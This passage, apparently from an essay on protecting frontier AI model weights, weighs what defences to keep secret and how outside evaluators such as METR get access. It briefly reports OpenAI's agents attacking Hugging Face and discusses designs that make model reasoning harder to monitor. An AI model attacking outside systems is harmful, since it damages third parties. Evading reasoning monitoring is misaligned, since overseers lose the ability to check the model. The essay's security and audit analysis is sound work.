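| Use of two-person approval, one-way links and hardware limits | Yes | These also work against a thief who knows about them |
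| Size of a hardware limit | Usually | Knowing the limit does not let a thief exceed it |
| Alarm thresholds and locations of honeypots | No | A thief could avoid them |
| Software flaws awaiting repair | Only after the repair | They may offer a direct way in |
| Names of people who can copy weights | No | A recruiter would know whom to approach |

Kerckhoffs's reasoning also implies that the items that should stay secret should be few and easy to replace, like a key. A security team can move a honeypot or change a threshold in an afternoon, and should do so whenever someone who knew about it leaves. A building's layout is much harder to change, so if the whole defence depends on thieves not knowing it, one disloyal employee can defeat that defence for years.

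Chips and buildings are harder to repair than ciphers. Attackers can keep using the TEE.fail method, for example, until customers replace their processors. This is a good reason to delay publishing the exact steps, but a much weaker reason to hide that the flaw exists, because customers need to know to guard the servers.

### The dispute over outside access in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, developers and their critics argued about similar questions, though more about AI models' behaviour than about theft. That summer, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express, the researchers had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

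OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two organizations also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

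Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR. According to the Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to him.

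OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company gave no details and said it generally kept such matters private. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings.

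The researchers dispute this account. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and the three researchers' published letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's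 spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. All three had pressed the company to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, and they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside assessors.

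Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not said what information it means. The disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove its case, since they may have shown whether there was a leak. A company that takes insider theft seriously has to investigate unapproved channels. But Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, and a security team depends on staff to report problems. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an auditor, and through which channel, would have helped both OpenAI and the researchers.

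In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had warned the company's board about Chinese spies. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what information the company meant.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating with outside evaluators over who controls publication. Both had promised them editorial independence in September, but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Anthropic said the accounts did not accurately describe all its discussions.

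On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may publicly question them as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

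Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, began in that tier. New evaluators therefore have an incentive to be agreeable until Anthropic trusts them with more freedom.

Excluding the architecture makes sense as a security measure, because anyone who sees it can easily remember it. The exclusion also hides something relevant to safety, since Balesni and his colleagues were worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. It matters less for an audit of weight security, because an auditor does not need to know how the model works to check who may copy the weights and how fast data can leave. However, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have covered misalignment, sabotage and automated research, so they do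 not show whether a criminal gang or a foreign state could steal the weights.

Every auditor is another insider. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible, the invented figure used earlier for employees, adding six auditors brings about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of them is corruptible. The auditor's own systems may also be easier to break into than the developer's. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen an API key it held for public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

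### Ways to share part of the evidence

Embargoed disclosure gives a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. The GPUThor researchers, for example, warned Nvidia about seven months before they planned to release their code. An embargo works well if the researchers set the date and keep to it, since a manufacturer with no deadline could delay indefinitely.

An embargo may not keep a flaw secret from states. Nevo says capable attackers can break into the systems researchers use to report flaws. He also says Chinese rules require anyone with a presence in China to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. A well-connected state may therefore know about a flaw during an embargo while most developers do not. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by quickly warning the developers who depend on the affected hardware, even if they tell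 them only which servers need a guard.

Auditors with government security clearance could test a developer against methods that states keep classified. Thiergart considers US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, but clearing a few dozen auditors is a much smaller task than clearing thousands of employees. A bigger problem is that auditors who break in with a classified method may not be allowed to tell the developer's engineers what to repair. RAND also warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil. Cleared auditors would answer to the same state, so a developer would need firm limits on what they may take away.

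Published summaries are easier to arrange. METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than relying on Anthropic alone.

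A summary is more useful if it describes what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. A summary of a security test could be similarly specific without revealing where the defences are. It could include the class of attacker that the testers imitated, how long the testers had, what they could not examine, and whether they reached the weights.

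Evaluators know that developers still decide whom to give access. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered companies a "silent exit option" and contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but if companies can leave quietly, a published report may cover only the companies that were content with it.

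According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter demanding broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

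Tests on retired hardware would provide missing evidence about data-centre accelerators without exposing a secret model. A developer or cloud company could give used accelerators to a university, where researchers could open them, place sensors beside the chips and run an open model such as Llama. Because old boards may still hold data, the donor would have to remove the storage chips or choose machines that had never held secret weights.

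Results from an older chip on a laboratory bench would not transfer exactly to a new one in a crowded rack. But if researchers recovered even a few weights under those conditions, developers would know they urgently need to shield their accelerators. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a better method might still succeed. Researchers should announce such experiments in advance and publish the failures too, because otherwise the record will include only successful attacks.
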